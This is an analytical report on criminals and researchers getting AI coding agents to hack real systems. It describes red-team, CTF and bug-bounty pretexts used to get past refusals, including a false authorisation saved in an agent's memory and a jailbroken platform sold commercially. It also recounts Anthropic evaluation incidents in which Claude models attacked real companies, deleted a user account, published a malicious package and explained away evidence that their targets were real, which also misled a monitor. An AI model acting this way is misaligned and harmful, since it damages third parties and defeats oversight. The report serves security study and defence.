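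The attack on the water utility is the clearest example of Claude contributing judgement as well as labour. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had set out to reach industrial equipment or knew much about it. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server connected to the utility's industrial systems, judged it a valuable target, and tried many passwords against it. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the equipment. SOCRadar credits the utility's better-maintained software and stricter handling of credentials with limiting the wider intrusion.

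## The novice who breached fourteen companies

In early June 2026 a friend of OALABS, a malware research group, asked it for help with a server that an intruder had taken over and was using to attack other companies. The intruder worked mostly with Claude Code and to a limited extent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before cleaning the server, the friend downloaded the intruder's working directory, which held more than 1,000 agent sessions and files documenting breaches of at least 14 companies. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published on 16 June, identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least one generation behind the newest models by then.

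The attacker presented every request as part of an authorised red team exercise, and he often supplied little else. In an example from SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, he pasted in a list of addresses with a two-word instruction to scout them. Claude worked out which services were reachable from the internet, looked up publicly documented flaws, wrote code to exploit them and extracted data. He left most decisions to the model, unlike the attacker in Mexico, who had written Claude detailed instructions. OALABS suspects that another AI agent wrote some of his prompts, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*.

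### What the logs can and cannot show

Both agents ran on the hacked server and stored their sessions there, so OALABS could read the attacker's prompts, the commands that followed, the models' written reasoning and any notices that a request appeared to break the provider's rules. Unlike the evidence on GTG-1002, which came from the company whose product the attacker had used, these logs came from the server's owner. They record failed requests as well as successful ones.

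The attacker clearly didn't expect anyone else to read his conversations with Claude, so he probably wasn't staging them. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education, and he later revealed his home internet address while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own servers. SlashGear reports that OALABS first suspected he had planted the CV to mislead investigators, but concluded that it was genuine. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

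However, the forensics blog post *Claude Code Session Logs as a Forensic Artifact* (2026) points out that Claude Code's logs have no protection against tampering, and anyone who controls the machine can change or delete them. The attacker seems unlikely to have edited them selectively, since he left his CV in the files. But he could have deleted sessions for other reasons or run some attacks elsewhere, so 14 companies is a minimum.

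The logs are also poor evidence of how much the pretext contributed. The attacker used the red team story throughout, so there are no similar requests without it for comparison. Opus 4.5 might have carried out many of the same tasks without the story, although OALABS concludes that the attacker "simply had to use the correct framing". The models' written reasoning doesn't settle this, because it isn't always an accurate account of what determined their answers.

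There is also no record of what this man could do without an agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, found that AI as of April 2026 made attack capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI help had generally struggled, and the benefit was statistically insignificant. The newer finding makes it plausible that this attacker succeeded because of Claude, though it can't establish that for one person.

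### The stolen Claude installation

The attacker stole this copy of Claude Code from a Czech software developer, who had used it on a rented server to design websites and do other harmless work. The server was compromised on 2 February 2026, according to the session logs, and two weeks later the attacker copied all of it to a machine he controlled. His working directory contained other stolen Claude installations in compressed archives, so he probably stole them routinely.

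A copied installation can keep working because coding agents save their login data on the machine where they run. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a study of the files these agents leave behind, found that the files may include access tokens, which prove to the provider that a user has already logged in, and refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. A thief who copies both may not need a password. If the developer's login still worked, Anthropic would have seen a customer with a history of building websites, and checking that customer's identity would not have exposed the attacker.

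Other attackers have also used stolen access. In one campaign described in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), a hacktivist used stolen API keys, the codes that let programs log in to a provider's models.

### Ten policy flags

Across more than 1,000 sessions, Claude raised nine policy flags and Codex raised one. The attacker usually got past them by making the request sound less aggressive and emphasising the authorised exercise more.

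These ten flags probably undercount the times a model objected. Help Net Security reports that the attacker usually overcame Claude's reluctance by claiming to be authorised, and some of that reluctance may never have triggered a formal flag. The count also can't give a refusal rate, because one session can contain many requests. The 1,000 sessions may include some of the developer's harmless ones, because the stolen installation still held the developer's old logs. OALABS refers to more than 1,000 attacker sessions, but it gives the same figure for everything it recovered.

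RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, an experiment with human participants, found that half of those with AI access met refusals at least occasionally. Of that half, 40 percent needed three or more follow-ups. This is consistent with the OALABS case, whose attacker would also count as having met refusals, because a person can be refused a few times and still get nearly everything they ask for.

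OALABS researchers ran into multiple policy violations when they used Claude to build a program for analysing the recovered sessions. That is more trouble with Claude's safeguards than one might expect from the attacker's experience, though the comparison is loose because the researchers may have used a newer model with stricter safeguards. Still, it fits the false refusals that Campbell and colleagues counted in older models.

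### Why asking for money contradicted the story

Most of the flags came when the attacker asked how to turn stolen data into money. The models often recognised that this was unlikely to be part of a legitimate red team exercise, but they had rarely objected to the intrusions that produced the data.

The attacker's story explains scanning servers, exploiting a flaw and copying some data, but not selling the data, because no client hires a tester to find buyers for its own secrets. A model can detect this mismatch without identifying the client, just as Claude objected to deleting logs in the Mexican case.

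OALABS writes that often the only difference between a red team exercise and a ransomware attack is "who pays for the report". That is roughly right for the technical work, but it understates the difference in what happens afterwards, when Claude and Codex raised most of their objections.

The contradiction was harder to see when the attacker asked for valuations, because testers rate the risks they find and a client may reasonably want to know what a breach would cost. For each successful intrusion, Claude wrote a penetration test report that included dollar estimates of what the data could earn. In another session the attacker asked it to estimate the ransom value of information from several companies, calling this cybersecurity research. Claude ranked the companies by projected amount in a report titled "Goldmine". A client has no use for such a ranking, so Claude had good reason to doubt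 the story.

The attacker eventually also got a list of ways to profit, including extortion, selling access or data, email fraud against businesses and direct theft. By then the attacker had already taken the companies' data, so a refusal could not have undone the breaches. It would only have withheld some advice, much of which an ordinary criminal would already know. Flagging the request might be more useful, because it could prompt a review of the account's earlier activity.

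According to BGR, the attacker got past every refusal but one. When he tried to steal data from the digital accounts of a private person and their family, Claude refused on the grounds that authorised red teams do not target specific people. That rule is too broad, since red teams do try to trick individual employees. But an employer can authorise tests only of its own systems and staff, not of the private accounts of an employee's relatives.

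This probably explains why the refusal lasted. The attacker could present a question about ransom as one about business risk, but no company could plausibly have authorised an attack on a family's accounts, so repeating the claim of authorisation would not have helped. This is only one refusal, though, and he may have given up sooner than he did elsewhere.

### No confirmed profit

Nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made any money. He came closest with a machine that routed bitcoin payments on the Lightning Network, a system for making such payments quickly. Its wallet held about 69.71 bitcoin, worth roughly $4 million, but he couldn't take the coins because the file holding the keys was encrypted. He may have sold data or access through channels that the agents never saw.

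The attacker had data from at least 14 companies. This was bad for the victims even if he found no buyer, because he would still have the data and could try to sell it later.

### Cisco Talos's collection of recovered logs

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, covers many attackers, unlike the OALABS case, which concerns one. Talos collected prompt logs from machines running applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

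Talos calls its collection a "significant corpus" but doesn't say how many logs, sessions or attackers it contains, how many attackers used a testing pretext, or how often models refused. It says only that claims to own the target were among the most common ways of getting past safeguards, that it found many successful uses of the CTF and bug bounty labels, and that most of the time the attacker just claimed to have permission and the model complied. The sample is also skewed towards attackers careless enough to expose their logs. Most of the case studies identify the model only as "AI", so it's hard to tell which versions behaved this way or whether their replacements still do.

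A precise count might not be possible even with every log, because Talos often couldn't tell whether a claim of authorisation was false. In one case, spanning 64 sessions, a Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator kept test spreadsheets and supplied a report attributed to a security company, which suggests real consultancy work. But the operator also acknowledged that a server address did not belong to the target, and the logs show later password attacks on that same infrastructure. If trained investigators with the full history can't classify such a case, a model that sees only one session will often get it wrong.

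The model responded inconsistently to this operator. It refused to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation, and it declined to build a form for stealing employees' passwords. In other sessions, a short claim to own the site or server was enough, and active attacks followed. One log contained around 1.9 million passwords that the model's program had tried without success.

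Models also asked a less experienced user for proof. When this person wanted to test a company's systems, the model said that unauthorised testing was illegal and asked for a bounty programme's web address or a written scope. At times, however, the user got further just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

Another user, whom Talos considers a legitimate researcher, gave the model instructions listing the systems that a real private bounty programme covered, those it excluded and the rewards it paid. The model cooperated without difficulty. An attacker could copy these details, so they don't prove authorisation. But unlike a bare claim of permission, they let the model check whether each target is covered.

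In some cases the model objected only after it had done the harmful part. One operator said he was stress testing his home network's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic. The model built the tools he asked for, then began to object as evidence accumulated that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. He insisted that the devices were his own virtual machines. The model kept resisting, but it had already delivered the basic program. The story told by OALABS's attacker also became implausible too late to prevent the main harm.

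A model may invent support for a claim it has accepted, as happened in a bulk-mail case. The operator wanted to send messages to millions of addresses, and the model initially objected that people in another company's customer data had never signed up for his service. When he claimed that they were former users of his own site, the model accepted this without evidence and dropped its objection. The dataset names pointed to other companies, but the model suggested that they were only internal labels, an explanation the operator had not offered. His claim to own the data had the same role as an attacker's claim to own a target, although he did not claim to be a security tester.

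Attackers don't always need a pretext. A framework called Hephaestus split intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents and described their tasks in neutral words. Talos found that the models showed little or no resistance. Since no agent was given the whole operation, the attackers had less to justify. The people behind Hephaestus compromised several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

Talos and OALABS seem to disagree about how much AI helps beginners. Talos found that unskilled users produced limited tools that they could barely improve, while experienced ones built very effective platforms. OALABS's attacker had little skill and still breached 14 companies. Both findings can hold if an agent can get a beginner into poorly protected systems but doesn't supply the rest of a criminal business. The lack of confirmed profit in the OALABS case fits this explanation, although one case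 isn't enough to establish it.

### The argument against stricter refusals

In a note in OALABS's report, the editor, a professional reverse engineer who has had to work around false refusals himself, argues against responding to the case with more refusals. He thinks broader restrictions would obstruct legitimate red teams, while attackers could probably do the same things with less restricted models such as Kimi. He adds that even people may not be able to distinguish a red team's tasks from real hacking. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who do such work for a living.

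Talos has some evidence that attackers switch models when one refuses. A Spanish-speaking operator spent a lot of time trying to persuade a model that had refused to help him find flaws in Telegram apps, then moved to an uncensored model and made much faster progress. OALABS's attacker collected stolen copies of Claude rather than relying on an openly available model, perhaps because he valued its abilities, or only because stolen access was free and harder to trace. Refusals can therefore slow attackers down, but less so as unrestricted models improve.

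The editor's argument is strong for scanning and exploitation, where honest and dishonest requests look alike. It's much weaker for ranking victims by ransom or breaking into a family's accounts. Honest testers have little or no reason to ask for either, so refusing these requests more firmly would hardly affect them. But it would not have prevented the 14 breaches, because Claude had completed them before the attacker asked about money.

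### Reusable forms of the pretext

Some attackers avoid having to persuade the model in every session. One Russian-speaking fraudster in Talos's study saved a note in the model's persistent memory, which carries over between conversations, claiming to be a penetration tester with pre-approved targets. Every later session then began with the false authorisation in place. The configuration file in Anthropic's GTG-2002 extortion case had a similar effect.

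A seller known as Trim has gone further and made the pretext part of a commercial product. Maor (2026), working for the security company Cato Networks, traced Trim's activity in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*. In March 2026 Trim published advice on a Russian-language crime forum for getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus, including to pose as a legitimate security auditor. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by June he was selling what he called a penetration testing platform, based partly on Claude Opus 4.8, with his jailbreaks built in.

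If the product works as advertised, its buyers don't have to invent a cover story or even know that the model needs one. Calling it a penetration testing tool also gives them a respectable way to describe it. But the performance claims come from Trim's own sales material, and he has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

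## Real targets presented as practice exercises

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 refused to attack a remote server for researchers at the security firm Hacktron. The researchers then disguised the server as a capture-the-flag (CTF) target, and Claude broke into it. They were security professionals, so they lied only about the target. They used the resulting exploit to get into OpenAI's community forum, reported this to OpenAI, and then took over an OpenAI employee's account to show how far the access went. This is Hacktron's own account, published in September as *Hacking OpenAI* (2026).

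### What Hacktron tested and with whose permission

Hacktron was exploiting a flaw in how Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's community forum, processed uploaded images. It started with a copy of Discourse on its own machines, where Claude Opus 4.8 helped find the flaw but could not write an exploit that worked with the normal protections switched on. Opus 5 came out on the evening of 24 July and had written a working exploit by the next morning. The only refusal Hacktron mentions was for remote systems. It is sensible to refuse there, since attacking a copy on your own computer harms nobody.

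The disguised server hosted a forum that Hacktron had set up on Discourse's hosting service. Hacktron left Claude to work unattended, and about four hours later Claude could run code on the server. The researchers then ran Claude's script against OpenAI's forum. A flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system let them move from the forum to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of its active members. After sending OpenAI a first report, they took over an employee's account and used its Codex agent to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code. They say they stopped there and did not look at the code.

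Hacktron could authorise attacks on its own machines, but it was only a customer of the hosting service, so permission to break into those servers had to come from Discourse. OpenAI's bug bounty didn't authorise testing the forum either. In a comment printed in Hacktron's account, OpenAI says that the bounty explicitly excluded such testing, and that it paid the $6,500 reward for the finding on its own side, not for the actions against Discourse. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* and Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* both describe the hack as bounty work, which that comment shows to be misleading. OpenAI is now partnering with Hacktron to look for vulnerabilities, according to the firm's staff profile *Mohan Pedhapati*, but that agreement came after the attack and doesn't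 authorise it.

Hacktron seems to have acted in good faith, since it reported its findings promptly and made limited use of the access. But Claude could not have verified this in advance, and a criminal could have used the same pretext.

### What the disguise achieved

TechRadar, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hacktron used a special version of Claude for qualified security practitioners. Tom's Hardware says this version relaxes some restrictions on cyber work. If both are right, even the version meant for professionals was reluctant to attack remote systems, and Anthropic's vetting of users did not stop them from misdescribing a target.

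Claude also never had to accept a false story about OpenAI, because it only had to develop the exploit on Hacktron's test forum. People could then run the script on the real target, and technical limits on which systems an agent can reach would not have prevented them from doing so.

The targets' own defences did little to help either. Hacktron tried the same flaw on several other companies, sending thousands of images and repeatedly crashing their image processors, but knows of only one, Shopify, that noticed. The model's refusal matters more when the target is this unlikely to detect an attack.

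However, Hacktron describes the refusal and the disguise in a single sentence. It does not report trying again without the disguise, so Claude might have cooperated after a few more undisguised attempts.

### A CTF claim made to Gemini

Google had reported a simpler version of this pretext in November 2025. An attacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a CTF exercise, and Gemini provided information that could help exploit the system.

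According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the attacker seemed to learn from this and began many later prompts with a similar claim. The attacker asked for help with phishing, exploitation and developing web shells, which are programs for controlling a hacked web server. This went on for several weeks, according to another Google summary.

Google's case is somewhat better evidence than Hacktron's that the CTF story changed the model's answer, because the model refused, the attacker made the CTF claim, and the model then helped, all in one interaction. It isn't a controlled test, since the attacker may also have changed other parts of the request. Google identifies the model only as Gemini, so the version is unclear.

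The Gemini attacker claimed to be in a CTF and got advice. Hacktron wanted an agent to connect to the server and attack it, so Hacktron changed what the agent would see there. A claim alone takes less work, but an agent that can inspect the target has more chances to find evidence against the claim.

Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the same prompts would be benign if a real CTF player had written them. This is convincing for questions about a vulnerability but less so for phishing. Most CTFs have no real staff or customers to trick, so a request for help with phishing is some evidence against the story. Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets, and says it strengthened its classifiers and Gemini itself to refuse help with such attacks.

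### CTF tests that reached real companies

A model can also attack a real target when the description it was given is unintentionally false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during CTF tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

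Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet accessible. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers that Anthropic adds to released products.

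In a September reassessment, Anthropic added an incident from January 2026 that its first search had missed. Each incident involved a different model.

| Model | What it did | Signs of a real target | How it responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's system after accidentally cutting off its own target | Hosts with no clear link to the exercise | Briefly wondered whether they were unrelated, then continued |
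| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, in four runs | A live website and data on real users | Recognised the company as real, but continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Real sign-up checks, payment pages and security certificates | Considered that the internet might be real, then dismissed the idea |
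| Internal research model | Broke into a server near its own target | Genuine security certificates and, later, a real company's name | Decided it was in a replica of the internet, but stopped after recognising the company |

The internal model's decision to stop looks less reassuring given Anthropic's later experiments, which replayed the transcript from that point. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

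### How the models explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 did the most to maintain its false description of the setting. It had read a document in the exercise suggesting that its target would install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for most Python software, but no package by that name existed there. To publish a malicious one under that name, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It took hundreds of actions trying to get a phone number to register an email address, and even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, before finding an email provider that didn't require one. A security company's scanner was among the systems that installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from the scanner to enter the company's database.

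Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real and unacceptable attack. It then dismissed this concern, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the certificates, and partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct.

A realistic target could still be part of an exercise, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was able to interpret the evidence much better than it had during the incident. When separate copies of the model saw each tool output on its own, they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

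Recognising evidence that a target was real didn't necessarily change what the model did. Anthropic replayed the transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued towards the attack in about 45% of replays either way. In another version, one line of tool output stated that the host was live and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

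These results changed Anthropic's view of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models had "arguably reasonably" believed that their targets were simulated. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, but METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check at least the worst case.

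These prompts mistakenly included the same false statement that an attacker might include deliberately. This suggests that a wrong belief about the setting can have the same effect as a lie, and that an attacker's cover story may not need to be very good. When evidence from a live server contradicted the CTF story, Mythos 5 took it as a sign of an elaborate simulation. In the bulk-mail case that Cisco Talos described, the model also invented an explanation for evidence that didn't fit the operator's story.

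The comparison is limited because these models started in a real exercise, with a fictional company and a planted flag, and then worked for 10 to 34 hours. A model has much less reason to think it is in a CTF when a stranger merely mentions one.

### Real targets and authorised targets

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the model could reach the website from the exercise network and the names matched. It then downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account.

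Anthropic replayed the original transcript to test which kind of evidence would have stopped the model. Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's systems in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record for a business that had existed for years barely changed this rate (67%). A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was read-only. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

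This makes sense, because penetration testers routinely attack real systems with permission. Opus 4.7 questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked the model whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always answered that it was not authorised, though the wording of the follow-up may have prompted that answer. Still, a model might avoid this mistake if it considered who had given permission before attacking each new target, at least when nobody is lying to it.

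Reminders of the scope also helped, but their effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message limiting it to the systems named in its task came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity outweighs the instruction. If so, this could also help explain why Claude kept working in the GTG-2002 extortion case after the cover story had stopped making sense.

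Some of the models also lacked a good way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but the command for doing so didn't work. In replays where Anthropic gave the internal model a working exit, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### Newer models and monitors

Anthropic also built a simulated CTF whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Opus 5, the model that Hacktron deceived, did so in 31%, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models did this only after saying that the environment was fake. They were right, so the test can't show how often they would do the same to a real company.

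A false description of a target can also mislead the systems that monitor a model. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5 and Opus 5 flagged all three of the July incidents at the opening instructions, probably because those instructions described an offensive CTF. Claiming to be in a CTF might therefore trigger these classifiers, whether the claim comes from an attacker or from a student who really is in one.

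## Measuring what a claim of authorisation does

No investigator of the real attacks reran a conversation without the cover story to see whether the model would have helped anyway. Experimenters can run that comparison, but two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models attack a server 400 times, with the attacks presented as authorised testing, and found no refusals. Campbell and colleagues studied requests from student defenders and found that models refused requests that included a claim of authorisation almost twice as often as requests without one.

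The effect of a claim is the refusal rate with the claim minus the rate without it, for the same requests. Erdem measured only the rate with the claim. The models refused nothing, but they might have refused nothing without the claim too, so Erdem's result doesn't contradict a finding that claims increase refusals. Campbell and colleagues measured both rates, but on different sets of requests, and then tried to correct for the difference by rewording some of the requests.

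### 400 attacks on a practice server

Erdem's server had three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop built for security training, a remote login service with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in. A control program told each model that it was a penetration testing AI carrying out an authorised assessment. It also named suitable tools and set out the stages of the attack. Attackers use the same kind of role as a pretext, but Erdem owned the server, so the authorisation here was genuine. For up to 25 rounds, the model proposed a command and the program ran it and returned the output. Each model made 100 attempts in late March 2026.

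If a model refused in the first two rounds, the program restated the authorisation and continued. A later refusal ended the run. Erdem's main result is that no model kept refusing after this restatement, but the logs contain no real refusals at all. The 91 refusals the program recorded for Claude were all error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers.

| Model | Runs that exploited all three services, out of 100 | Why the other runs fell short |
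|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 8 gave up early, 7 ran out of rounds |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Server overload cut 39 short |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 23 ran out of rounds, 21 declared the job finished too soon |
| qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 52 declared the job finished too soon, 20 gave up early, 3 ran out of rounds |

Claude exploited all three services in every run that the overload didn't cut short. The other models seem to have failed for lack of skill or persistence. Gemini's early exits, for example, came after a scan made the server look offline when it wasn't.

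In an earlier draft, Erdem reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude, but withdrew the figure because the logs showed that error messages had been counted as refusals. The errors came back in about half a second, while Claude's real answers took between two and five seconds. In one run, Claude had already completed four rounds of the attack under the same instructions when the first error appeared. This is a good reason to be wary of any refusal rate counted by a program and not checked by hand.

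A model that never refused in 100 runs could still have a true refusal rate as high as about 3.7%, based on a 95% confidence interval. The uncertainty is greater for Claude because some of its runs failed before it gave any answer.

A much bigger limitation is that Erdem never ran the attack without the authorised-testing frame. The web shop is a well-known training application, so a model could have recognised it as a practice target without being told. All 400 runs might have gone the same way after a plain instruction to break in. Without a control group, the result can't provide much support for the theory that a model's training to be helpful competes with its training to be safe. Erdem acknowledges the lack of a control group but still calls the result the strongest direct evidence yet for that theory.

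The choice of models also limits the result. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, the qwen model is small enough to run on a researcher's own computer, and the other two are budget versions of larger models. Erdem describes all three cloud models as "frontier", though the term fits the budget ones less well. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, but Erdem has published all 400 logs, so readers can check the reported absence of refusals.

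### Claims of authorisation in students' requests

The student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied produced single questions, not agent sessions. The three 2024 models refused 21.8% of requests that contained a claim of authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Among requests that contained attack vocabulary, they refused 50.0% of those with a claim and 28.7% of those without.

The data may not show that a claim of authorisation backfires, but Campbell and colleagues suggest two plausible reasons why it might. The claim may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or it may resemble the false claims that people make in jailbreak attempts, which the model has learned to distrust.

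One problem is how they identified the claims. A program labelled a request as claiming authorisation if it contained any of eleven terms. Some of these, such as "blue team" (a team of defenders) or the competition's name, do indicate a legitimate exercise. Others are much weaker, including "our network" and "defender". A student asking how to configure Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, could therefore have counted as someone claiming authorisation. (Campbell and colleagues describe an exception that stops "PowerShell" from counting as the attack term "shell", but no similar exception for this.)

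Even the clearer terms don't express the claim made in the testing pretext, which is that the user has permission to attack a system. A student who mentions the blue team is saying that they defend one.

The groups are also small. The published percentages imply that about 135 of the 2,390 requests contained a claim, and that the models refused about 29 of them. About ten contained both a claim and attack vocabulary, so the 50.0% refusal rate for that group represents about five refusals. The 95% confidence interval for five out of ten is about 24% to 76%, which includes the 28.7% rate for requests without a claim. The interaction is therefore too uncertain to support any conclusion, although Campbell and colleagues call it "particularly striking".

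The program that counted refusals made mistakes as well. It searched the models' answers for certain phrases, among them "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain either, so the program probably counted some good answers as refusals. This may have inflated the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis in particular. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%. (Those 200 can't be typical, since the program found refusals in only 12.2% of the whole set.)

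Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds. That is fair for each rate separately, but the difference between them could still be biased. If models add more warnings when a user mentions an exercise, the program could count extra refusals in that group even if the models helped just as often.

Even if the difference is real, it may arise because students are more likely to explain themselves when they ask for something that sounds dangerous, and the models refuse because of the request rather than the explanation.

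### The rewording test

To separate the effect of the claim from that of the request, Campbell and colleagues took the refused requests that contained a claim, removed the claim while keeping the technical content, and resubmitted them to the models. The refusal rate across all requests that had originally contained a claim fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from about 29 refusals to 18 or 19. They present this as causal evidence that the claim itself provokes refusals.

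However, Campbell and colleagues reworded only the requests that the models had refused. A model can answer the same request differently on different attempts, so some refusals would have turned into answers without any rewording. They did not retest the requests that the models had answered, so no changes from answer to refusal could offset this. They would have had to resend the refused requests unchanged to measure how much of the fall in refusals came from chance, and they describe no such control.

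Newer models also show some of this variation. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, sent identical requests several times to five models and found about 7% disagreement, averaged over all requests, over whether the model gave full help. The disagreement is probably larger for borderline requests, which are the ones a model is likely to have refused once. Chance could therefore explain a good part of a change involving only about 11 requests.

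The rewording also didn't always remove the claim. In the one example that Campbell and colleagues print, the new version replaces "competition" with "challenge" but still presents the task as practice, and the model answered it. Both versions give much the same excuse, so the example doesn't show that removing an excuse got the model to answer.

The study is decent evidence that mentioning authorisation did not reliably help honest defenders in 2024, but much weaker evidence that it hurt them.

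### Which differences could explain the results

Erdem's tasks were openly offensive and the students' tasks were defensive, yet Erdem saw no more refusals than Campbell and colleagues did. Other differences must therefore matter more than the harmfulness of the task.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the two studies counted refusals. Campbell and colleagues included vague and watered-down answers. Erdem's program relied mainly on explicit refusal labels, and if a model gave a vague answer with no command in it, the program prompted it again for one. Erdem's count would therefore have missed hesitation that Campbell and colleagues would have included in their refusal rate.

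Erdem and the students also put the claim in different places, Erdem in the standing instructions that define the model's job and the students in a question. Campbell and colleagues predicted that telling an agent in its instructions that it is authorised might make it refuse more often. Erdem's four models gave no sign of this, since none of them refused.

The two studies also differ in how often the models would have refused without any claim. The models answered most of the students' questions anyway, so a claim could do little to reduce refusals, but it could still increase them by drawing attention to the risk. Models may refuse an openly offensive request unless they are given a reason to agree, such as a claim of permission. The same claim could therefore increase refusals of harmless-sounding requests and reduce refusals of dangerous-sounding ones. Neither study tests this idea, but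 a third comes closer.

### Agent sessions with a stated scope

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 as agents looking for flaws in websites that appeared to belong to power companies, government bodies, healthcare providers or transport operators. Each model attempted each of the 20 tasks five times.

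One version showed the models simple dummy pages at a real organisation's web address, and the instructions gave them only the role of a security researcher. Another used the organisation's actual website, with the researchers' own vulnerable pages inserted. The instructions for this version also set a scope and rules that allowed active testing only on the inserted pages.

| Model | Refusals with a bare role | Refusals with a scope and rules |
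|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

The instructions never said who had approved the test. Yet when Jones and colleagues asked the models afterwards why they had cooperated, explicit authorisation and the test's scope were among the most common answers. On a related set of tasks, 69% of the explanations mentioned a defensive purpose, which the instructions had not stated either. Models may be wrong about their own reasons, but these answers suggest that the models took a list of limits as proof that somebody had given permission.

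The comparison is imperfect because the websites changed along with the instructions. If anything, a real hospital website should make a model more cautious than a crude dummy page, so the websites probably don't explain why refusals fell. The wording of the task is a more serious problem, because models given the bare role had to exploit any flaw as fully as they could, while those given a scope were asked to test and report. This milder wording may explain some of the drop. With the bare role, the models also had to attack several well-known organisations without stated permission, which could explain why refusals started so high.

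Even so, milder wording alone probably does not explain the fall from 100% to 0% for Sonnet 4.5. The result fits the idea that a claim of authorisation helps most with requests a model would otherwise refuse. It also resembles the Mexican breach, where Claude began to cooperate after receiving detailed written instructions.

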